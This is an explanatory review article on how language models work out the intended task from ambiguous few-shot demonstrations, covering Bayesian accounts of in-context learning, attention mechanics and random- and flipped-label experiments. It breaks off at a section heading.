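# How language models infer the task from ambiguous few-shot examples, and what the number of examples changes

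## Prompts whose examples fit more than one task

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In in-context learning, the model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe this as a widely used way to adapt a large model with an instruction and a handful of input-output pairs. Each pair is called a demonstration, example or shot, so a 5-shot prompt contains five pairs and a 0-shot prompt contains none. The query input follows the demonstrations, and the model must supply its output.

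Demonstrations help to settle what the task is. On its own, the text "Albert Einstein was" could go on with "physicist", "German" or "wise", as *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. With "Nikola Tesla was inventor", "Isaac Newton was mathematician" and "Marie Curie was chemist" in front of it, only an occupation continues the pattern. That case is easy because every demonstration points to the same task. Here is a harder one:

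```
let  → let
put  → put
make → made
swim → ?
```

The answer is "swam" if the task is to give the English past tense and "swim" if the task is to copy the word. Two of the three examples fit copying, and only "make → made" rules it out.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested prompts with this mix. They collected 20 English verbs with identical present and past forms and put them at random positions in past-tense prompts. Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with roughly two billion parameters, answered correctly on 96% of 3-shot prompts without such verbs, 98% of those with one and 66% of those with two. Each test set had only 100 items, so the difference between 96% and 98% is not meaningful, but the drop to 66% is.

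The two copied verbs may have misled the model, but an explanation that fits about as well is that they added very little. A 3-shot prompt with two such verbs has only one informative example, and the same model scored 62% when given a single ordinary example.

Whether examples are ambiguous depends on which candidate tasks are considered. The rule "replace k with d" also fits all three lines above, and it turns "swim" into "swim". Hardly anyone would intend that rule, but nothing in the prompt excludes it. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, note that a set of examples can be consistent with arbitrarily many tasks, even an infinite family. Experimenters make the problem manageable by naming two candidate tasks in advance. An example is then ambiguous if it fits both, as "let → let" does, and unambiguous if it fits only one, as "make → made"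 does.

### Five families of ambiguous tasks

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the past-tense experiment to five families of tasks, each with its own ambiguous and unambiguous examples.

| Intended task | Ambiguous example | Unambiguous example | Source of the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English present to past tense | let → let | make → made | Some verbs have the same form in both tenses, so the pair is also a copy |
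| English to French | menu → menu | soldier → soldat | Some words have the same spelling and meaning in both languages, so the pair is also a copy |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 | onion → 玉ねぎ | Some Japanese outputs are also correct Chinese, so the pair is also an English-Chinese translation |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese script | 堂 → 堂 | 卫 → 衛 | Many characters are the same in both scripts, so the pair is also a copy |
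| Capitalisation | Jupiter → Jupiter | indigo → Indigo | Proper nouns already begin with a capital, so the pair is also a copy |

In four of the five families, the rival task is copying, so the ambiguous examples are easy to spot without understanding the task because their input and output are identical. A model that only gave less weight to repeated words would seem to be giving less weight to ambiguous examples. The Japanese family is a useful check because its rival task is another translation, and its inputs and outputs never match. However, it also has a surface hint, since 玉ねぎ contains kana, the Japanese syllabic script, which Chinese does not use.

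For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran five ordinary tasks: country to capital, person to sport, park to country, present to past tense, and English to French. The last two also appear among the ambiguous families, so one can compare prompts for the same task with and without deliberate ambiguity.

Their ambiguous prompts contain about two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one, a ratio chosen to create a real conflict while keeping measured accuracy away from both ceiling and floor. The ratio can only be approximate. A 3-shot prompt has two ambiguous examples and one unambiguous one, a 5-shot prompt has three and two, and a 10-shot prompt has seven and three. The share of unambiguous examples is thus a third, 40% and 30% respectively, which matters when comparing prompt lengths. Models also tend to favour examples near the end of a prompt, so the experimenters used two placements of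 the unambiguous examples at each length.

### Underspecified prompts, mixed prompts and ambiguous inputs

Suppose the line "make → made" in the prompt above were replaced with "hit → hit". Every demonstration would then be ambiguous, and the prompt would be underspecified because nothing in it would favour the past tense over copying. The model would still produce an answer, but that answer could only reflect preferences it learned in training.

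In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues used such prompts to measure those preferences. They gave models 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. A model that gives such a review label 1 is following sentiment, and one that gives it label 0 is following topic. Over a balanced test set, the shares for the two features add up to 100%, and a 50-50 split indicates no preference.

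The two versions of GPT-3 in this experiment strongly favoured sentiment over topic, text length or the presence of particular words. On tasks with pairs of texts, the base version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version with additional training on instructions followed the meaning. Neither showed a clear preference on toxic comments. These preferences may not hold for newer models, but the difference between the two versions suggests that a preference depends on the model and its training, and can't be predicted from the prompt alone.

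When a prompt's examples fit more than one task, none of those tasks is a wrong reading of the prompt. Accuracy on such a prompt therefore measures how often the model's answers match the task the experimenter intended, which the prompt didn't specify.

A mixed prompt, such as the let/put/make prompt, contains both ambiguous and unambiguous examples, all consistent with one task. Because the examples favour one task, an answer that fits only another task is an error, and models do make such errors. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asks about the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task is to name a product's producer. North Korea could be the missile's producer or its country, but Apple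 is not a country, so the Siri pair rules out naming the country. The model answered "America" instead of the producer, Dodge.

More examples often turn an underspecified prompt into one that identifies its task, and AmbiBench, a test built by Tamkin and colleagues, makes it possible to calculate how quickly. Every sentence in the test has two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The label, X or Y, depends on only one of the features. Because the letters are arbitrary, one example is not enough to tell which feature determines the label. That requires two examples that agree on one feature and differ on the other. If the features vary independently and their values are equally likely, each example after the first has a one in two chance of providing that contrast, and the probability that *n* examples leave the task ambiguous is 1/2^(n−1).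 This is 1/4 for three examples, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

This calculation assumes a reasoner that makes full use of every contrast. Tamkin and colleagues included such an ideal reasoner as a benchmark, and all the models they tested in 2022 fell well short of it. The past-tense prompts also differ from AmbiBench in that a single line such as "make → made" is enough to rule out copying.

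Both situations differ from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the latter with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" and the task of finding whom "her" refers to. More information about the nurse and the doctor would help, as would asking the user. Twenty solved examples of the same task would not help, because the sentence itself is ambiguous.

Models do not reliably signal this kind of ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B Instruct can arbitrarily pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer with apparent confidence. Its measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it got wrong. Asking models to state their confidence in words worked better for some of them. These results are for ambiguous questions and may not hold for ambiguous few-shot examples, but they are a reason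 not to treat a confident answer as proof that the prompt had only one reading.

### How information moves from the examples to the answer

Explaining how a model settles on one reading of a mixed prompt requires a few terms for its internal parts. These models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and they work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. It processes these vectors in a series of layers, each of which adds its results to the vector at each position. This running total is called the residual stream, and later layers use what earlier layers have added to it.

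Attention heads move information between positions, while the rest of the computation in a layer treats each position separately. Any information from the line "make → made" that affects the model's answer for "swim" must therefore pass through attention heads, possibly in several steps.

A head computes three vectors at each position. The query vector at the receiving position is compared with the key vectors at the positions it can draw on, and the closeness of each match determines how much of the corresponding value vector the head copies. (This query vector has nothing to do with the query input, despite the name.) In symbols, and leaving aside a scaling constant, the weight of position *i* is

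weight(i) = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

where q is the query vector, kᵢ is the key vector at position *i*, and the sum runs over all available positions. The weights add up to 1. Take three positions whose keys match the query with scores of 0, 0 and 1. Their weights are 21%, 21% and 58%. If the last score rises to 2, its weight becomes 79%, so modest changes in the match can shift attention a good deal. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

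Queries and keys thus control where information comes from, while values control what information arrives. Researchers can test the two separately by patching, which means recording activations (the vectors a model computes) in one run and substituting them in another. If replacing only the keys changes the result, the result depended on where the information came from.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the prompt above, the representation of "make → made" can therefore include information about "let → let", but not the other way around. The last position can attend to the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues put a tab between input and output and a line break between examples, so the last position is the tab after the query input, where the model has to predict the answer. Certain attention heads write their output there, and the sum of those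 outputs, called the function vector, represents the task.

### The models behind the internal evidence

Most of the discussion of mechanisms below draws on the two papers on past-tense and similar prompts, one by Bakalova and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. Both come from the same research group at Saarland University, and together they cover six open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

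| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Length of the vector at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 208 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16 | 672 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 32 | 1,472 | 4,608 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 672 | 3,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

The evidence covers some models more thoroughly than others. Bakalova and colleagues studied only Gemma 2. They concentrated on the 2B model to keep the computation manageable, and chose five tasks on which it scored between 88% and 100% so that they had clear behaviour to explain. They checked whether the same routes between positions sufficed in the 9B and 27B versions, but ran their finer interventions only on the 2B model. Wang and colleagues analysed all six models, but present their main results on Gemma 2 2B unless they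 state otherwise. Only the 8B Llama was further trained to follow instructions, so the evidence mostly describes models that simply continue text.

The tasks are also narrow. Each maps a short input to a short output, so the experimenters can control the ambiguity and look for the answer at a single position. Wang and colleagues call these toy tasks and leave longer reasoning to future work.

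## Task inference as weighing evidence between known tasks

With both mixed and underspecified prompts, a model has to choose between tasks it learned in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described this choice as Bayesian inference, the standard way to update probabilities given new evidence. In their account, training gives each task a prior probability, and the demonstrations raise the probability of the tasks that fit them. The model's answer is an average over the tasks, weighted by their updated probabilities.

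The account starts from the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so a model predicts its words better after inferring from the first lines that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a text a latent concept. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" is not a natural document, but its lines have a concept in common too, and a model that infers concepts from documents may be able to do the same with the prompt. In symbols,

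P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query input) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. The model therefore doesn't have to commit itself to a single task. If two tasks are equally probable, each contributes half of the final prediction.

### The odds between two tasks

With only two candidate tasks, A and B, and examples that are independent of each other given the task, Bayes' rule reduces to a multiplication:

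P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = P(A) / P(B) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

rᵢ = P(xᵢ, yᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ, yᵢ | B)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, and P(A) / P(B) is the prior odds, before any examples. Each example, with input xᵢ and output yᵢ, multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio rᵢ, which is how many times more probable that example is under A than under B.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for copying over past tense, and "made" follows "make" with a probability of 95% under the past-tense task and 1% under the copying task. The pair "make → made" then favours past tense by 95 to 1. The pair "let → let" is equally probable under both tasks, so its ratio is 1. If "swam" has the same probabilities as "made", the formula gives the following results.

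| Unambiguous pairs in the prompt | Odds of past tense to copying | Probability of past tense | Probability of the answer "swam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.6 to 1 | 91% | 87% |
| 2 | 1,003 to 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 95,264 to 1 | 99.999% | 95% |

Adding ambiguous pairs doesn't change the odds in any row, because each pair multiplies them by 1. The let/put/make prompt thus has the same odds as "make → made" alone. In a majority vote, by contrast, the two copied verbs would outweigh the third. Bakalova and colleagues' results are closer to the Bayesian pattern, since Gemma 2 2B did about as well with one informative verb alone as with two copied verbs added. Its accuracy was well below the 87% in the table, but the table's numbers are only illustrative, and a lower likelihood ratio or a stronger prior would lower them.

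### Evidence from the inputs

The example above assumed that the inputs were equally probable under both tasks. In general, an example's probability has two factors:

P(x, y | task) = P(x | task) × P(y | x, task)

The first factor can favour one task even when the second does not. We would expect a past-tense task to list only verbs, but a task of copying arbitrary words to include nouns and adjectives too. Suppose that one in five words in a copying prompt is a verb, and that the relative frequencies of different verbs are the same in both tasks. Each verb input then favours past tense by 5 to 1, whatever its output. Three pairs such as "let → let", which fit both tasks, multiply the odds by 125, so prior odds of 9 to 1 for copying become about 14 to 1 for past tense.

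An example whose output fits several tasks can still be evidence for one of them, because its input may be more typical of that task. The strength of this evidence depends on what the model learned about typical inputs. If the copying tasks in its training data also used lists of verbs, a list of verbs would no longer favor past tense over copying. Inputs do little to distinguish English-to-French translation from copying, since a list of English nouns suits either.

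Xie and colleagues' theory includes evidence from the inputs. They proved that, when the examples can't fully separate the tasks, a bound on the remaining error falls as each example gets longer, since a longer input contains more information about the task. This evidence may also be one reason demonstrations with random labels can still help a model.

### How fast the intended task should win

Xie and colleagues had to account for prompts being unnatural text. A biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps between examples add noise to the inference. Their main theorem requires the information in each example to exceed this noise for every competing task. It also assumes that the intended task occurs in the training data and that the model has learned their distribution exactly. Under these conditions, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one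 as the number of examples goes to infinity.

To see what happens when models learn their training distribution only approximately, researchers trained small models on an artificial language with five latent concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept, or every possible transition between symbols but no concepts. In-context learning also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from training, which fits the idea that these models select among known tasks.

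An infinite number of examples is a long way from three or ten. Tong and colleagues proved a result about the speed of the process. They assume a finite set of tasks, an intended task with a positive prior probability, and demonstrations that are independent draws from that task. Any two tasks must differ in their distributions of input-output pairs, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio must have a finite average. Finally, training must have paired the prompt's instruction with the intended task at least sometimes. Then, with probability 1, for all sufficiently large numbers of examples N,

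| P_model(answer | prompt) − P(answer | query input, intended task) | ≤ β · exp(−αN) + ε

The first term on the right shrinks exponentially. The second, ε, is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and adding examples does not remove it.

The rate α depends on the competing task that is hardest to distinguish from the intended one, as measured by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per example (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). In a prompt of English verbs where nine out of ten are regular, such as "walk → walked", every example is strong evidence against copying. But the regular verbs fit the rule "add -ed" just as well as the past tense, so only the irregular verbs can distinguish those two tasks. If each example favours past tense over copying by 95 to 1, and each irregular verb favours it over "add -ed" by the same ratio, ten examples provide a factor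 of 95¹⁰ against copying but only about 95 against "add -ed". The model may therefore rule out copying at once and remain uncertain between past tense and "add -ed" for much longer.

Ambiguous examples slow the process in the same way. If two thirds of the examples have a ratio of 1, the average log ratio falls to a third, and nine examples shift the odds only as much as three unambiguous ones would. The prior affects the starting point but not the rate, so it is part of β. If each unambiguous pair favors the other task by 95 to 1, two pairs would cancel even prior odds of 9,000 to 1 for copying.

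In this theory, repeating an instruction word for word adds no evidence, because the copies all come from a single choice of wording. Independently chosen paraphrases can add some if the tasks differ in how people phrase them.

The theorem does not specify how large N must be, so it can't show whether three, five or ten examples are enough in a given case. It also assumes that examples are drawn at random from the task, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed the share of ambiguous examples in each prompt. Only the reasoning about likelihood ratios applies to their prompts.

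Multiplying the ambiguities of individual examples gives the wrong result when the examples fit several tasks equally well. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, defined the ambiguity of a message as a bound on the probability that it has a meaning other than the intended one, and argued that the ambiguities of independent messages multiply. Two messages with an ambiguity of 10% each would have a combined ambiguity of 1%. Suppose, however, that two tasks are equally common and two examples fit both equally well. Each example alone leaves a 50% probability for the wrong task, so Jiang's rule gives 25% for the pair. Bayes' rule still gives 50%, because neither example favors either task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* also disputes the implication that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity. It attributes that implication to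 Jiang's neglect of unequal priors, and derives a threshold for in-context learning instead. But the two-task case shows that the rule can fail even when the priors are equal.

### Why simpler tasks can win ties

Copying is a single rule, but many tasks are families of rules. "Translate the word" could mean translation into any of dozens of languages. The likelihood of such a family is an average over its members:

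P(examples | family) = Σ P(examples | rule) × P(rule | family)

A broad family of rules divides its probability among many rules, most of which will not fit the examples. Even if one of its rules fits perfectly, the broad family can therefore end up less probable than a narrow one. Statisticians call this the Bayesian Occam's razor.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers prefer simpler explanations. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols. An order-1 chain uses the last symbol, and an order-3 chain uses the last three. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a learner that looked only for the closest fit would have no reason to choose order 1.

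The experimenters trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences from both types of chain, generating a new random chain for each sequence, and then tested them on sequences from unseen chains. When a sequence came from an order-1 chain, the predictions came to match the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the current one. They came to match frequencies based on the last three symbols only when the sequence came from an order-3 chain.

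A standard approximation for long sequences shows how the likelihood produces this behaviour:

log P(sequence | family) ≈ log P(sequence | best rule in the family) − (d / 2) · log T

Here d is the number of free parameters in the family and T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain has 54, so the order-3 family has a much larger penalty. If the next symbol depends on the last three, the order-3 family's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T. If it doesn't, the penalty favors the simpler family. Deora and colleagues explain their results by this balance, and found the same preference in transformers trained on linear regression and on artificial grammars.

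They also tested GPT-4, which they had not trained for this task. Each example was a string of bits with an output that fitted two rules, copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. A Bayesian learner might do the same because there are fewer copying rules. For strings of five bits, five rules copy one bit and ten take the majority of three. If the two types are equally probable, as are the rules within each type, and one rule of each type fits all the examples, the odds are 2 to 1 for copying. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then copy every time. However, copying may also have been far more common in GPT-4's training data, and its answers don't show whether it copied for that reason or because the rule is simpler.

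The pair "menu → menu" fits both copying and translation. Suppose the translation could be into any of ten equally probable languages, and "menu" has the same form in four of them. The pair then has a probability of 1 under copying and 0.4 under translation, so it favours copying by 2.5 to 1. An example that fits two tasks is neutral only if it is equally probable under both, and it is often less probable under the broader task.

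Models that prefer simple rules when making direct predictions may not do so when writing out explanations. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, an incomplete description of a fictional world and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. For example, if the observations are that rats and squirrels are mammals, the single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" is better than a separate one for each animal. With one missing fact and the shallowest hierarchy of concepts, all the models found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time. With deeper hierarchies and several missing facts, accuracy dropped, and models often explained every observation but used more hypotheses than necessary.

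These results do not contradict those of Deora and colleagues. Sun and Saparov score hypotheses as simpler when each explains many observations, while the Markov-chain experiment concerns the number of parameters in a family. The models in the reasoning test also had to search for hypotheses, and they may have missed the simplest one without preferring a more complex one. Still, the results suggest that a model may not always find the simplest task behind a prompt, especially if that task is hard to find.

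### Tests of Bayesian behaviour

Under the odds formula, the order of the demonstrations should not affect the answer, because multiplication gives the same result in any order, but in practice it does. Xie and colleagues tested all 24 orders of sets of four examples from their artificial language on a small transformer. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. So even a model trained on data that matched the theory's assumptions departed from exact Bayesian inference.

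*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and generates further flips itself. Its forecast for flip 51 should equal its average forecast for flip 75, because the flips it generated contain no new information about the coin. A systematic drift would mean the model was changing its beliefs without evidence.

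Falck and colleagues ran this test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. When generating 25 coin flips, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Deviations were more common with 100 flips. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. With more data, uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

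That conclusion is convincing for exact Bayesian inference, but the longer sequences are a harsh test of approximate inference. As Falck and colleagues point out, small errors add up when a model generates a long sequence. If the chance of an error is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This matters less for few-shot prompts, which usually call for one short answer. Sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations matters more, since it affects the first prediction.

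Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied that one should ask how much such violations worsen predictions. They measure this in log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct outcome. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% with one order of the examples and 50% with another. The average loss is 0.576 bits, and averaging the two predictions first would reduce it to 0.515 bits. The difference of about 0.06 bits is the extra loss from using a single arbitrary order. They proved that the expected excess loss of a single order over a Bayesian predictor is the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus this extra loss.

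In their measurements, two Qwen2.5 models predicted only slightly worse than the Bayesian method. After 256 symbols from a random source, the 7B model's loss was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian loss with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits higher with four. For the 14B model, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. All four figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid probabilities near zero. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw symbol frequencies, most clearly when there were few examples.

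Not every order effect therefore refutes the Bayesian account, but this is only limited reassurance for someone using a 3-shot prompt, because the smallest losses occur with hundreds of examples. A low average loss also allows large changes on individual prompts. A drop in probability from 90% to 50% could change the model's answer while adding little to the loss.

Other researchers have tested the shape of the learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of a correct output after n examples. For two tasks it is

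P(correct) = (p₊ⁿ⁺¹ρ₊ + p₋ⁿ⁺¹ρ₋) / (p₊ⁿρ₊ + p₋ⁿρ₋)

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the intended task and its rival, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities they give to a correct example. With the invented numbers used earlier (priors of 0.1 and 0.9, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01), the formula gives the 10%, 87% and 95% in the table. For real use, Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted constant, because one example may count for more or less than one update.

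On small models trained on artificial data, this formula was the best of four at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, with a normalised error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. It had no such advantage on seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. When fitted to those models' curves, all four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore describe Bayesian inference as compatible with the models' behaviour, but not proved. Many processes produce a curve that rises and levels off, so a good fit alone would not prove it.

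Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, obtained more specific evidence by changing two things at once. They showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers in keeping with a certain persona, such as a narcissist. They also added a vector for that persona to the model's activations, a technique called steering. On the Bayesian account, the examples supply evidence and steering shifts the prior, so the two effects should add up in the logarithm of the odds:

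log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + a·m

Here b represents the prior, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the model's behaviour. (This α is unrelated to the rate in Tong and colleagues' theorem.) For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. An arbitrary learning curve need not combine with steering so simply.

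In the odds formula, every equally informative example adds the same amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues needed a version in which later examples still help but add less, so they included the exponent. If α were 0.5, the three unambiguous pairs in the worked example would yield odds of about 296 to 1, far below 95,264 to 1.

Their formula also describes averages over many prompts, and they considered only two concepts at a time, the persona and its absence. Every demonstration matched the persona, so the experiment did not test the prediction that matters most for mixed prompts, which is that a model treats an ambiguous example as neutral.

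Deciding which prior a Bayesian model should have is also difficult. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on a limited number of tasks, such as predicting draws from a fixed collection of urns with different mixtures of balls. One Bayesian strategy is to assume that a new sequence comes from an urn seen in training, and another is to allow for any mixture. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved as if only the familiar urns existed, while those trained on many generalised to new ones. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first but relied more on familiar urns after longer training.

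Wurgaft and colleagues attribute these shifts to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising every urn gives better predictions on the training data but is more complex, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. A model with three fitted constants closely reproduced the transformers' predictions in all three of the paper's settings, with a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression. The trade-off may also explain why Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on new concepts, since training on only five concepts did little to favour a general solution.

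Some researchers had called generalisation to new tasks non-Bayesian because the training data contained only a limited set of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be the best Bayesian strategy for a learner with a preference for simplicity, so whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions about the learner. The reply is reasonable, and their fitted model makes predictions that could have been wrong. But allowing different assumptions also makes the general claim that models are Bayesian harder to refute, because behaviour that conflicts with one prior may agree with another.

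## Surface cues that models follow

The inputs and the set of output words can both be evidence about the task, and a model can pick up both without working out how any input relates to its output. For example, film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" look like sentiment classification even if half of the labels are wrong.

### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of inputs and outputs matters in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, prompts with 16 demonstrations. The labels in a prompt were either all correct or each drawn at random from the task's labels. With random labels, scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

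Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with text from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Prompts with only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the text is laid out.

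Random labels are a mild test, however. If a task has two labels, about half of the random ones will be correct. The correct pairs are evidence for the ordinary task and the incorrect pairs are evidence for its reverse, so they roughly cancel and the model falls back on its prior. Making every label wrong is a harder test. It lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10 points, although the model still did better than with no demonstrations. The effect of changing the labels also varies between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one set of financial texts, even random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

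Later experiments found that the pairing of inputs with labels matters more than the first results suggested. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared default and flipped labels over 100 runs for each combination of task and model. When a model performed better than chance with the default labels, it usually did significantly worse with the flipped ones.

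### Recognising a known task and learning a new mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that two abilities were at work. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, then answering from what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. If a model relied on task recognition alone, then

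P(y | query input, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = P(y | query input, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ)

and shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference to its answer.

They measured task recognition by using random labels. They measured task learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so that a prompt might use "0" for positive reviews and "1" for negative ones. They randomly reassigned these labels for every prompt because they had found that models tended to associate even a digit such as "0" with "negative".

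Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight randomly labeled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters, already scored about 10 points above chance. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the ordinary ones. Accuracy with arbitrary labels improved less on natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on the easier task of sentiment analysis.

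Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models follow a label's usual meaning or the mapping shown in the examples. They flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", gave 16 examples per class, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the flip would keep its usual score, while one that learned the new mapping would fall below 50%. With all labels flipped, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

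They also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had extra training on instructions. The extra training improved accuracy with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but made the models worse at following flipped labels. Measured against the correct labels, where a lower score means more flipped answers, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no instruction-trained version fell below chance. Instruction training does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also trained on instructions and flipped most of its answers.

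Model size has since turned out to be a less reliable guide to whether a model learns flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it compared learned them on tasks such as hate-speech detection, and that accuracy rose with the number of examples. Two of these models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, have only 1.3 and 1.2 billion parameters. Neither is a standard transformer, but the models with attention throughout improved the most.

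Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a more negative conclusion about eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible when the two differ. Any model would therefore score zero, even one that had learned the flipped mapping perfectly.

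After eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true label for 47.4% of film reviews in one of the paper's datasets and the flipped label for 52.6%. It had scored 90.4% without examples, so the examples changed its answers, but it did not learn the new mapping. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, so the model had to choose between that instruction and examples that contradicted it. This is a different problem from learning an odd mapping from examples alone.

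The flipped examples helped on one task, which was to judge whether two questions were duplicates. The same model got 40.6% right without examples, 71.6% with eight flipped ones and 78.4% with eight correct ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than pairing inputs with their correct labels, much as in the experiments with random labels.

Training may also affect the balance between task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

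### Right types, wrong pairs

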